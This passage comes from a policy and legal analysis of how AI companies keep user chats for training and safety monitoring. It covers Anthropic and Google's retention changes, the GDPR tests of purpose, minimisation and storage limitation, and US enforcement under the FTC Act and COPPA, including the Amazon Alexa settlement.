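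CX Today's headline overstates the retreat. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still listed a 30-day minimum as the default for six models, including the new Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. The page offers temporary zero retention only for Fable models. Eligible customers can use it for their own internal applications, and some companies with products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers, but Anthropic can withdraw it. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026), published when news of the plan leaked in August, pointed out that changing who holds a compulsory copy does not get rid of it. The change helps a law firm a good deal if it is worried about a breach at Anthropic, but less if it didn't want the copy to exist at all.

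### Training, safety and customer pressure

The table sets out the old and new terms of each change.

| Change | Before | After | Default | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer chats, August 2025 | 30 days | 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Training on unless the user refuses; previously off | Model development and safety improvements |
| Google, search and related histories, summer 2026 | Period chosen by the user | Same for the history; up to 4 years for training data | Carried over from the user's earlier setting | Improving services, including AI models |
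| Google, same histories, 30 November 2026 | Refusing training meant turning history off | Users can refuse training and keep history; no new period announced | Training on with history unless the user refuses | More detailed control for users |
| Google, Gemini chats with history off, November 2026 | 72 hours | About two months | History and training reportedly off; previously both on for adults | None reported for the longer period |
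| Anthropic, strongest models, June 2026 | Nothing kept for businesses with zero retention | 30 days | Compulsory | Detecting misuse across many requests |
| Anthropic, same models, from September 2026 | 30 days | 30 days, with the option of storage under the customer's control; temporary zero retention for some | 30 days | Combining privacy with detection of misuse |

Anthropic's retention periods can be used to roughly separate the effects of safety monitoring and training. Anthropic keeps a consumer's chats for 30 days if she refuses training, and says it already stores consumers' chats for safety purposes. It also chose 30 days for businesses that use its strongest models, where it has ruled out training. Anthropic therefore appears to think that safety monitoring takes about a month for an ordinary chat that nobody has flagged. It keeps such chats for another four years and eleven months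 if the consumer allows training.

Google's retention periods follow the same pattern, though less clearly. It keeps Gemini chats for about two months when the user saves nothing, and training data from its search services for up to four years. By default, it saves Gemini chats for 18 months. That period is harder to attribute to either purpose, because until November the same setting controlled both the user's chat history and Google's use of chats for training. Once users can choose separately, the number who save their chats but refuse training will give some idea of how much storage users want for themselves.

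On this evidence, companies do face pressure to keep data for training, and those that act on it keep data for years longer. Safety monitoring adds weeks or months, but it also affects people whose data is not kept for training, including businesses that had paid for privacy and individuals who had switched everything off. However, the evidence comes from only two companies, both of which publish unusually specific retention periods. In the policy that King and colleagues read, Meta told users that it keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own and others' interests. A company with such loose terms could start keeping chats longer for training without changing its policy.

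Customer pressure clearly influenced Anthropic's retreat, since the company worked out the new system with its customers while a competitor was offering them an alternative. Its influence on Google is less certain, because Google did not say why it changed its mind about search histories. User complaints probably mattered, but the threat of a lawsuit may have too. Google may also have wanted Search to match Gemini, where it had just separated history from training. That change followed an online discussion, begun on 4 November, about Google's training on paying subscribers' chats.

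Anthropic's five-year retention period has lasted much longer. *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company's log of policy changes, runs to July 2026 and shows no change to it. Consumers had less leverage than businesses. They perhaps also had less reason to complain, because they could refuse training from the start without losing their chat history, a choice Google's search users did not have until November.

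Even when companies made concessions to customers, they seldom shortened retention periods. Google gave search users some control over training, and Anthropic gave business customers control over where the monitoring data is stored. The clearest exception is the temporary zero retention that Anthropic gives eligible businesses. Anthropic has not offered this to consumers, whose chats it keeps for at least 30 days unless they delete them sooner.

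## How European law treats keeping data for undecided uses

Suppose an online shop sells ovens with a five-year guarantee and keeps its customer support chats for five years in case of a claim. In December 2026, the chats from December 2021 are due for deletion. A manager wants to keep them because they might be useful for AI one day.

Under the GDPR, which the European Commission has proposed to amend, the shop has to pass five tests. It needs a specific purpose for keeping the chats, and that purpose has to be compatible with the one it collected them for. It may keep only what the new purpose requires, and only for as long as that purpose lasts. It also needs one of the law's legal grounds for storing the chats.

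The manager's plan fails the first test. The shop then considers a narrower plan, to train a model that answers customers' questions about ovens and to delete the chats by 30 June 2027. That plan has a good chance of passing all five tests, but only if the shop gives up much of the archive.

### How specific a purpose has to be

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, explained this requirement in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) (*Digi*). A company has to identify its purposes by the time it collects the data and state them clearly.

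Under European law, "might be useful for AI later" fails as a purpose for keeping personal data because the other legal tests all depend on the purpose. A shop that doesn't know what it will build can't say which parts of a customer chat it needs, when it will have finished with them or what its customers should expect. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that the purpose determines what a company must tell people, which data it may select and how long it may keep that data.

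European regulators advised against purposes as vague as "future AI" long before companies trained chatbots on customer records. In Opinion 03/2013, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators, interpreted the purpose limitation principle in the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It advised companies to avoid generic descriptions of purpose such as "marketing", "IT-security" and "further research", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013).

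In a press release about the opinion, the Article 29 Working Party (2013) accepted that existing data "may be genuinely useful for other purposes" and saw value in allowing some additional use. But a company can rely on that flexibility only once it has a new purpose to compare with the old one.

Developers of general-purpose language models can't list everything people will do with the finished model, so CNIL requires them to state their purpose by naming the type of system and the capabilities they can reasonably foresee. It rejects "development of a generative AI model", which leaves out the capabilities, and "development and improvement of an AI system", which leaves out both. It accepts, as a stated purpose, developing a large language model that can answer questions, write emails, reports and code, translate, summarize, correct and classify text, and analyse feelings.

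By this standard, "developing a language model" is too vague on its own, but a developer could fix it by adding a sentence about what language models ordinarily do. The description CNIL accepts covers most uses of a language model, so it rules out very little. CNIL acknowledges in *AI and GDPR* that it applies the rule flexibly to general-purpose systems.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects a little more than the Working Party, which it succeeded. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the EDPB wrote at the request of the Irish regulator, repeats the Working Party's view that a purpose must be "clearly and specifically identified". It tells national regulators to expect details of the type of model, its expected functions and anything the developer already knows about its use, such as whether the developer will sell the model or use it internally.

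CNIL and the EDPB both accept that a developer may not know what people will use its model for, but the manager doesn't know whether there will be a model at all. He could copy CNIL's approved wording into the shop's records, but without an actual project the shop still couldn't show a legal ground for keeping the data.

The oven support model easily meets the requirement for a specific purpose because its use is known. CNIL treats this as the simple case, in which the purpose of developing a system is specific if the purpose of the finished system is.

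### Whether the new purpose is compatible

If a shop collected chats to help customers with their ovens, training a model on those chats is a different purpose. Unless the customers consent or a law provides for the training, the shop has to show that the two purposes are compatible. A company that names training as a purpose when it collects the data avoids this test. The test therefore matters most for archives that companies built before they thought of training on them.

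Article 6(4) lists five factors, which the CJEU applied in Digi. In April 2018, after a server fault, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied the records of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It had collected the data to run their subscriptions and copied them to carry out tests and correct errors. The court looked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes and found one, because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service that customers were paying for. It thought this use was within customers' expectations. Nothing in the case file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the copying in itself had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing. The court left the final decision to the Hungarian judges but plainly leaned towards finding the purposes compatible.

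The table applies the same factors to the oven support model and, for comparison, to a sale of the chats to an AI developer.

| Factor | Training the shop's support model | Selling the chats to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Fairly close: both help people with ovens, though mostly different people | Weak: the developer wants material for its own products |
| Context and expectations | Customers were writing to the shop, but few in 2021 would have expected it to train a model | Customers had no dealings with the developer |
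| Nature of the data | Mostly routine, with an occasional mention of illness or debt | The same |
| Consequences for customers | Small, if the model cannot repeat their details | Hard to predict, because the shop loses control of the copies |
| Safeguards | Replacing names, restricting access, deleting by a fixed date | Contract terms that the shop would struggle to enforce |

The case for the support model is reasonable, though weaker than Digi's, because Digi was repairing a service for the same people whose data it copied. The sale would probably fail, so the shop would need its customers' consent. Archive sales of the kind now common among failed American startups are therefore much harder to justify in Europe, at least while the records still identify people.

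The Working Party was stricter about companies analysing large datasets in ways that directly affect individuals. It found that "specific opt-in consent will almost always be necessary" for this, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton & Williams posted to a mailing list of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses. A model that used the complaints in the chats to decide who gets a refund would directly affect the people who made them, unlike a model that explains how to clean an oven.

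The EDPB has said little about how compatibility applies to AI. In Opinion 28/2024 it said only that the compatibility test may be relevant and that national regulators should assess it. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* (Velli, 2025) points out that such an opinion covers only the questions submitted to the EDPB, and the Irish regulator had not asked about compatibility. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) exclude companies' own data and, on purpose limitation, refer readers back to the opinion. Companies with large archives of customer records therefore have little official guidance on the test that matters most to them.

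### Keeping only what the purpose requires

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits a company to personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. The CJEU's strongest ruling on this principle came in a case that the Austrian campaigner Maximilian Schrems brought against Meta, Facebook's owner. According to *CJEU* (2024), by the campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, Meta's advertising used all the personal data the company had ever collected, some of it dating back to 2004.

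In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the court held that data minimization bars a platform from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without restrictions on time or type of data. It also called unlimited storage for that purpose "a disproportionate interference" with users' rights, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. According to noyb, the limit applies even when users consent, and national courts must work out the details.

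A company that keeps every chat forever for AI training also sets no limit on time or type of data. It could argue that training differs from advertising because an advertiser profiles each user, while a developer looks for patterns across many people. That might persuade a court that training itself interferes less with people's rights. It is a weaker defence of the storage, since a breach would expose the same conversations whatever the company planned to do with them. The ruling makes unlimited retention for training hard to defend, but it does not help decide whether five years is too long.

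Under Opinion 28/2024, using personal data is unnecessary if a company could achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. The EDPB also told regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of data. But how much data a company needs depends on how broadly it defines its purpose. Almost any text is relevant to a model meant to answer questions about anything, so CNIL's generous standard for general-purpose models weakens data minimization too.

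Because the shop's purpose is narrow, it can justify keeping less data. Suppose it has 50,000 chats, of which 20,000 concern deliveries and payments and 10,000 concern ovens it no longer supports. It should delete those 30,000. It should remove addresses and order numbers from the rest, and it could replace names with fake ones, as the EDPB suggests for language models. If a trial showed that 5,000 chats worked as well as 20,000, the shop would have no good reason to keep the other 15,000.

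### When the data have to go

Digi may well have been entitled to make its test database, but it forgot to delete it. In September 2019, nearly 18 months later, an "ethical hacker" told the company that he had accessed data on about 322,000 people and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi corrected the fault, offered him a reward, deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints, about 248,000 euros. The regulator found that the failure to delete the database had directly allowed the breach, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*.

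The CJEU held that storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), forbids a company to keep such a database for longer than the tests and corrections require. Digi argued that it had overlooked the database, but the court considered this irrelevant. A company must be able to show that it keeps data only for as long as necessary, and storage that was lawful at first can become unlawful once the data is no longer needed. The manager would be deliberately keeping data without a purpose, which Digi did by accident.

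For the support model, the shop plans to train until March 2027, test until June and then delete the chats. It could choose a later date if it had a reason, but retraining the model in 2028 would be a poor one, because by then the shop will have newer chats about newer ovens. A developer that regularly trains new general-purpose models can argue more plausibly that it will need old data again. But such a developer always has another model to train, so under this argument the data would never be due for deletion.

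The shop also has to choose its new purpose before it is due to delete the chats. Suppose it had kept them "for future AI" until 2028 and only then thought of the support model. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, the compatibility test comes "after" a company has met all the requirements for the lawfulness of the original processing. The shop would not have met them, because it should have deleted the chats in 2026. On this reading, a company cannot lawfully use data it should already have erased, even if it later finds a good use for it. If so, keeping data in case it is useful for future training is worth much less than it appears.

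### A legal ground for the storage

The shop needs a legal ground under Article 6 for as long as it keeps the chats. Until now it has relied on its contracts with customers. Recital 50 suggests that a company needs no separate ground for a compatible new purpose, but the CJEU stressed in Digi that all processing must satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6. Training a model is hardly necessary to honour an expired guarantee, so the shop would be safer relying on legitimate interest, which the EDPB assesses in three steps in Opinion 28/2024.

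The company first identifies its interest, which must be lawful, precisely stated and "real and present, not speculative". The manager's plan fails here too because the shop has no actual project, and borrowing CNIL's wording would not change that. The support model closely matches one of the EDPB's examples of a legitimate interest, a conversational agent that assists users. CNIL confirms in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* that a commercial motive is acceptable, though not for a system unconnected with the company's activities. According to *Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping also explain how to state this interest for a general-purpose model whose end use is undecided.

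The company then has to show that using the data will achieve the purpose and that nothing less intrusive would. If a model trained on oven manuals and invented questions answered customers just as well, the shop could not use the real chats.

Finally, the company weighs its interest against those of the people in the data, considering how private the data are, what harm could follow and whether people could reasonably expect the use. The EDPB warned that mentioning training in a privacy policy does not necessarily mean people can reasonably expect it. It also recalled an earlier case in which the CJEU doubted that Meta's interest in "product improvement" could override its users' rights, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it. That doubt could also apply to the many chatbot companies that train on chats to improve their products. The shop is in a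 better position because it has only a few thousand chats, and they are about ovens.

If the balance is unfavourable, the company can add safeguards. The shop could email its customers, wait a month before training and remove the chats of anyone who objects, without asking why. The EDPB lists a waiting period and an unconditional opt-out among its examples. But measures the law already requires, such as deleting addresses that the model does not need, do not count as added safeguards.

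Legitimate interest alone does not justify keeping health data. Suppose one customer mentioned her multiple sclerosis in a chat when asking for an oven with larger controls. The EDPB cites a CJEU ruling that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on using such data, unless an exception applies. The shop should therefore find and remove such chats before doing anything else with the archive. In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB leaves room for some leniency if a developer collects sensitive data incidentally despite precautions, but those guidelines do not cover a company's own records.

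### Whether training counts as research

A company could avoid some of these limits if its training counted as scientific research. Article 5 treats further use for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest as compatible with the original purpose, and allows longer storage with safeguards. In its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the EDPB says researchers may be allowed to keep data for future projects that arise from their first results. This is probably the closest the GDPR comes to permitting storage for undecided uses. The EDPB (2026) stresses in a factsheet on the draft that researchers still need a legal ground.

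Private companies' work can count as scientific research under the GDPR. Recital 159 includes technological development and privately funded research, and the EDPB accepts that commercial research can be a legitimate interest. But the EDPB insists that nobody may stretch the term "scientific research" "beyond its common meaning", and it looks for a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. Its draft lists six indicative factors. If a project meets all of them, the company can presume that it is research. Otherwise, the company has to justify calling it research.

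CNIL has five criteria for private research without public funding, and in principle a company must meet them all. The work should be new, creative and uncertain in its outcome, follow a systematic method, and produce results that others can reproduce or apply elsewhere. In CNIL's example, a developer builds a system to demonstrate that machine learning can work with less training data, and documents it for publication. The shop's support model clearly fails, since it answers familiar questions with familiar methods. An AI company has a good claim to be doing research when it runs an experiment and publishes it, but a poor one when it routinely trains a commercial product by methods it keeps secret.

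The same chats can serve both activities, and OpenAI gives both as reasons for keeping training data. The wording of Article 5(1)(e) is a serious obstacle to applying the exemption to such mixed use, because it allows longer storage only for data that a company will process "solely" for the exempt purposes. To keep data for longer, a company would have to store a separate research copy and not use it for its products. The archiving exemption helps even less, because it covers archives "in the public interest", not a stock of material for a company's future products.

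### Keeping the model after deleting the chats

By July 2027 the shop has deleted the chats but still has the model. It can keep the model indefinitely if the model is anonymous. Otherwise, the shop still holds personal data and needs a purpose, a legal ground and an end date for the model too.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A company that claims its model is anonymous has to show that, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant chance of somebody extracting their personal data directly or obtaining them by querying the model, even by accident. The company has to consider all the means reasonably likely to be used. A model designed to produce personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot qualify as anonymous.

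For other models, regulators decide case by case. They look at how the company chose and cleaned its data, how it trained the model and how well the model withstood simulated attacks. The EDPB cautions that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The shop's model will probably need more testing than one that only employees can use, because anyone can put questions to it. If the shop cannot document its claim that the model is anonymous, a regulator can find the shop in breach for that alone.

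The EDPB addressed anonymity again in July 2026 in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, in line with a recent CJEU ruling, the same dataset can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. If the shop sold its chats without the names, the buyer might therefore argue that the data it received was anonymous, even though the shop could still match each chat to an order. The argument would fail if the buyer could realistically work out who the customers were.

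### Models trained on unlawfully used data

According to Opinion 28/2024, if the shop had trained its model without a valid legal ground, a regulator could fine it or order it to erase the data it had used unlawfully. If the shop could not separate those data from the rest, the regulator could order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, if that was proportionate. The regulator could also consider whether retraining the model would solve the problem.

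Whether the shop may keep using the model depends largely on whether the model is anonymous. If it still contains personal data, the regulator takes the original breach into account when it decides whether the later use is lawful. If another company has taken over the model, the regulator considers whether that company checked where the training data came from, and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the original breach should not affect the model's later operation.

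This creates a possible loophole. A company could train a model unlawfully, make sure the model is anonymous, delete the data and keep using the model. The EDPB notes that regulators can still act against the original training, which partly closes the loophole. But a company that expected only a modest fine might still think the model was worth it.

This EDPB analysis covers only training without a legal ground, so it does not directly address a company that trains on data it has kept too long. The result should usually be the same because, as the CJEU pointed out in Digi, every ground in Article 6 other than consent requires the processing to be necessary. Once a company no longer needs the data for any valid purpose, it has normally also lost its legal ground for keeping them.

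## American retention rules and the cases brought under them

No general federal law requires a company to have a purpose for keeping its customers' chats, or to delete them once that purpose ends, though some states have privacy laws of their own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does most of the federal policing of consumer data, and it can act in two ways against a company that keeps data too long. It can enforce the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which protects everyone but does not mention retention, or the children's privacy rule, which explicitly limits retention but only protects children under 13.

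### The FTC's two routes

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company deceives people if it misrepresents a material fact or misleadingly leaves one out. The FTC could call it deception if a chatbot company promised to erase a user's deleted messages within 30 days but kept them for a year. The company would have broken no promise if it had openly told her that it would keep every message forever.

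The ban on unfair practices can apply even when a company has been honest, but the FTC has more to prove. The Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), which began a lawsuit against Amazon, sets out the test. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. A company that openly keeps chats forever could contest all three parts, arguing that nobody has been hurt unless the data leaks, that the baker could have deleted her message, and that a larger archive makes the chatbot better for everyone.

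The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) gives the FTC a firmer legal basis. Under the act, the FTC writes and enforces a detailed rule for online services aimed at children under 13, and for other services whose operators know they are collecting data from children that young. These services normally need a parent's consent before they collect a child's data.

At first the FTC only encouraged online services to destroy children's data they no longer needed. In 1999 it called timely deletion "the ultimate protection against misuse or unauthorized disclosure", according to *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2025). In 2013 it made deletion a duty, allowing a service to keep a child's information "only as long as is reasonably necessary" for the purpose it was collected for. This is close to Europe's storage limitation principle. A company that breaks the FTC's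 rule can be fined $53,088 per violation as of 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025).

### What Amazon kept

Amazon's Echo speakers run a voice assistant called Alexa. When a child asks an Echo for a joke, Alexa makes an audio recording and a transcript of the request. Amazon started selling Alexa products for children in May 2018, and by 2023 more than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, with their names, birth dates and genders.

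On 31 May 2023 the Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf, alleging that the company kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default, for adults and children, even if the account had been inactive for years. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information, Amazon added an option to delete recordings automatically after 3 or 18 months but left the default unchanged.

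Until mid-2019, according to the Justice Department, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript and continued using it to improve its products. The transcript and the "play" button both disappeared from the parent's screen, so parents had good reason to think Amazon had deleted the transcript too.

Amazon had similar trouble deleting the locations it collected through the Alexa phone app. It kept copies in secondary storage that users' deletion requests did not reach, and its employees regularly used those copies to improve Alexa. Amazon noticed the problem in February 2018 and marked it as fixed that October, but found in April 2019 that it was not. It did corrective work in September 2019 but kept finding deletion errors until early 2022.

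Between August 2018 and September 2019, Amazon gave 30,000 employees access to the voice recordings it had kept from users. About 15,000 of them had no business need for it, and many did not work on Alexa products. Amazon's policies prohibited such broad access.

The government brought four counts against Amazon. Two alleged that Amazon deceived users when it told them they could delete their location data and recordings. A third alleged unfair privacy practices. The fourth, under COPPA, alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings longer than reasonably necessary, failed to delete transcripts when parents asked, and gave parents incomplete information about their right to have data deleted.

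The unfairness count covered excessive retention only for children's recordings. For adults, the government objected to how Amazon handled deletion requests, although it said Amazon also kept their recordings indefinitely by default. The retention claims therefore did not cover adults who had never asked Amazon to delete anything.

### Whether training justified keeping the recordings

Amazon told the government that it kept children's recordings indefinitely to respond to the child, to let parents review what their children had said, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The third reason had some merit, because children speak differently from adults and a system trained on adults may misunderstand them. The government itself called the recordings "a valuable data bank" for training Alexa.

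The government replied that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request. It also denied that parental review or better speech recognition required Amazon to keep recordings forever, but it gave no detailed argument on either point. It did not say how long Amazon could reasonably keep a recording for training. Building a good speech model for children might require keeping recordings for two years or for ten, and the complaint rules out only an unlimited period.

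"Machine learning is no excuse to break the law," wrote Bedoya (2023) in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, which FTC Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter joined. The three commissioners said that a company's wish to improve its algorithms does not override a legal ban on keeping data indefinitely, and that companies must lawfully collect and retain the data they use to improve them. They addressed the warning to the whole technology industry, which they described as sprinting to amass data for large language models.

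Their argument is sound, but it applies only where there is a ban on keeping the data. COPPA provided one for children's recordings but not for the baker's chats.

No court has ruled on the argument either, because Amazon settled. Amazon publicly denied breaking the law and said it had discussed its approach to COPPA with the FTC before launching Alexa for children. It also pointed out that parents had to give verified consent and could choose how long it kept recordings. The FTC's case is strongest where those choices did not work, as with the transcripts. On the default itself, the two sides disagreed about whether a parent who could delete recordings but never did had in effect agreed to let Amazon keep them. COPPA favors the FTC here, since the duty to delete unneeded data applies even if no parent asks.

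### The terms of the settlement

On 19 July 2023, Judge Tana Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington signed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*. It required Amazon to pay $25 million and honor requests to delete voice recordings, locations and children's data. Amazon also had to find child profiles unused for 18 months and delete their personal information within 90 days, unless the parent asked to keep it or the child used the profile again.

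The order also bars Amazon from using data deleted under it to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes "any model, derived data, or other tool" developed with the data. But Amazon may keep using products it built before the deletion. Suppose a girl asked Alexa about dinosaurs in 2021, Amazon used the recording to train a speech model in 2022, and her father deleted it in 2024. Amazon could not use the recording for its next model, but it could keep using the 2022 model. The FTC had gone further in its settlements with Everalbum, a photo app, and Kurbo, a weight-management app, which required both companies to destroy models.

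The order also left most of the default in place. The government had called indefinite retention unlawful, but the order required automatic deletion only after a child had not used Alexa for 18 months. It set no maximum period for children who kept using Alexa, so a child who started at five and never stopped for that long could have seven years of recordings in storage by the age of 12.

The $25 million penalty was small for Amazon, equal to about 35 minutes of its annual revenue of more than $380 billion. It came to roughly $31 per child profile, or about 3 cents per recording if each child had made 1,000 requests. The company in the earlier example expected to gain 13 cents by keeping the baker's chat, so a penalty of this size would not have changed its decision even if it had been certain to be caught. The costs of complying with the order and of bad publicity may have mattered more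 to Amazon.

COPPA penalties can be much larger. In August 2026, TikTok and its owner ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million to settle a children's privacy case (Stimson, 2026, *TikTok agrees to pay $400 million to settle Justice Department children's privacy*). That sum may not be final. In September, a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have vacated an earlier consent decree between TikTok and the FTC (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy*).

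Amazon can still keep Alexa transcripts after deleting the recordings, but it now tells users so. It explains on its help page *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* that if a user chooses not to save recordings, it deletes the audio after handling the request and keeps the text for 30 days after the last interaction in that chat. It lists improving its services as one reason for keeping the text.

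### Other companies that kept children's data

Bedoya lists several other companies that the government accused of violating COPPA by keeping children's data indefinitely. In three of those cases, the problem arose in quite different ways.

| Company | Conduct alleged | Retention claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmodo, an education platform | Kept children's data indefinitely, including data from more than 600,000 children in 2020 alone | Breach of COPPA's retention limit | Settled in 2023; Edmodo must be able to justify its retention periods |
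| Microsoft, for its Xbox Live gaming service | Kept data from children who had started creating an account but never finished | Breach of COPPA's retention limit, exposing the data to unexpected uses and to outsiders | Settled in 2023 |
| NGL Labs, which owns an anonymous messaging app | Kept all its customers' data indefinitely, although complaints had alerted it to users under 13 | Breach of COPPA's retention limit, in a case brought jointly with California | Settled in 2024 |

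The Xbox case is the simplest. If a child doesn't finish signing up, the company has no account to run and soon has no reason to keep the child's details. Amazon's case was harder because the children were customers and the company could name a use for their recordings.

Edmodo's settlement is the most useful for dealing with vague claims that a company needs to keep data. Newby, Razmazma and colleagues explain in *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices* that Edmodo must show that each retention period is reasonably necessary for the original purpose. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows what it does with the data. Without such a term, the FTC would have to prove, without inside knowledge, that a company could have managed with less.

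### The 2025 amendments

The FTC approved changes to the COPPA Rule on 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Bedoya said that "a wave of companies" had begun to claim that keeping children's data forever was reasonably necessary, and that the new rule made clear it was not. He thought this especially important while AI developers were racing to acquire training data.

President Trump's freeze on new regulations then delayed publication. The FTC, by then under a Republican chairman, published a substantively unchanged version on 22 April 2025, according to National Law Review's *FTC Finalizes Updates to Children's Privacy Rule* (2025). It took effect that June, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it.

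The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) still allows companies to keep children's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary, and now also bars them from keeping it indefinitely. Each company must also have a written retention policy that states why it collects the information, what business need it has to keep it, and when it will delete it.

Under the old rule, a company whose app records children reading aloud and corrects their mistakes might have told parents that it kept recordings "for as long as necessary". Now it has to give a specific period, such as two years after the child last uses the app. According to Newby and colleagues, the company must include the policy itself in its online privacy notice, not just a link to a separate document. It can describe data by category, without listing every item.

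The IAB, an advertising trade group, complained that the FTC had underestimated the work involved and asked it to accept a general statement of purposes and periods. The FTC refused, and said it expected each company to need no more than about ten hours, since many already had such policies. Other companies wanted to keep some data indefinitely, for instance to preserve a player's scores or to serve families who had bought lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused that too, but said a company could keep data for a set time after a child last used the service or a subscription ended, if it had a business need and disclosed the period.

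The amendments also require a company to get separate, verified consent from a parent before it discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated that disclosures to train or develop AI are not integral. If the reading app wanted to sell its recordings to an AI developer, it would have to ask parents for consent to that disclosure, and it could not exclude children whose parents refused.

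This protection covers only disclosure to third parties, so it is narrower than the phrase "AI training consent requirement" in Data Protection Report's title suggests. If the reading app trained its own speech model, it would need the parent's ordinary consent to collect and use the recordings, but no separate consent for training. Amazon used Alexa recordings to improve Alexa, so the new requirement would not have applied to the conduct at the center of its case.

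The app could also send recordings to an outside firm for transcription, because the rule does not treat a firm as a third party if it only supports the service's internal operations. The firm becomes a third party if it uses the recordings for anything else, such as training its own models.

Data Protection Report notes that the FTC did not say whether companies need the new consent to train on data they collected before the rule took effect, what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training, or how the duty to delete applies to training data.

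### Improving products as a purpose

The FTC's original proposal would have let companies keep children's data only for the specific purposes for which they had collected it, "and not for a secondary purpose". The IAB asked whether improving products would count as a secondary purpose. The FTC replied that it had meant only undisclosed purposes, and deleted the phrase because it had caused confusion. A company may therefore collect children's data to improve its service if it says so in its notice, explains why it needs to keep the data and gives a deletion date.

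The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had suggested a stricter test under which companies could keep data only as long as was necessary and proportionate to provide the service the child or parent had requested. The FTC declined, saying the rule already limited both the collection and retention of children's data.

These two decisions leave companies considerable room to keep data for training. Suppose the company behind the reading app states that it keeps recordings for five years after a child's last use, to improve its speech recognition. If a girl uses the app from age 6 to 12, the company will delete her recordings when she is 17, and the oldest will then be 11 years old. The company has given a purpose, a need and a date. The FTC could still argue that five years is longer than reasonably necessary, but the company could answer that it trains a new model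 every year and that old recordings help each time.

The Kurbo case suggests that a fixed retention period does not always protect a company. Newby and colleagues report that the FTC objected to Kurbo keeping children's data for three years, even if the children had stopped using their accounts, unless a parent asked for deletion. But Kurbo had given no purpose for keeping the data that long, whereas the reading app has. The FTC has therefore condemned keeping data forever for training and keeping it for three years without a purpose. It is less clear how long a company may keep data for training, because the amended rule limits retention only to what is "reasonably necessary".

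### Ferguson's objection

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the FTC's chairman days later, voted for the amendments but called the ban on indefinite retention "poorly conceived". In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that the old rule already let companies keep data only while it served the purpose for which they had collected it. He saw no reason to make them delete data that still served that purpose after decades. He thought adults might be surprised to find their childhood diaries, photographs and emails erased because of the ban.

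He also argued that the ban would either have no effect or duplicate the old test of necessity. The rule does not define "indefinitely", so a company might comply by promising to delete data after 200 years. If the FTC rejected that promise because nobody needs a child's data for 200 years, it would be applying the old test. His fellow Republican commissioner Melissa Holyoak was also concerned about the wording, according to Privacy Daily's *Holyoak Sees Potential Changes for FTC's COPPA Rule* (2025).

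Ferguson is right that the word "indefinitely" restricts companies little by itself. The written policy does more, because a company has to publish a retention period and the business need for keeping the data. Parents can compare these policies and the FTC can challenge them, and few companies would want to publicly defend keeping data for 200 years. Before the amendments, a company could say that it kept data for as long as necessary without specifying how long that was.

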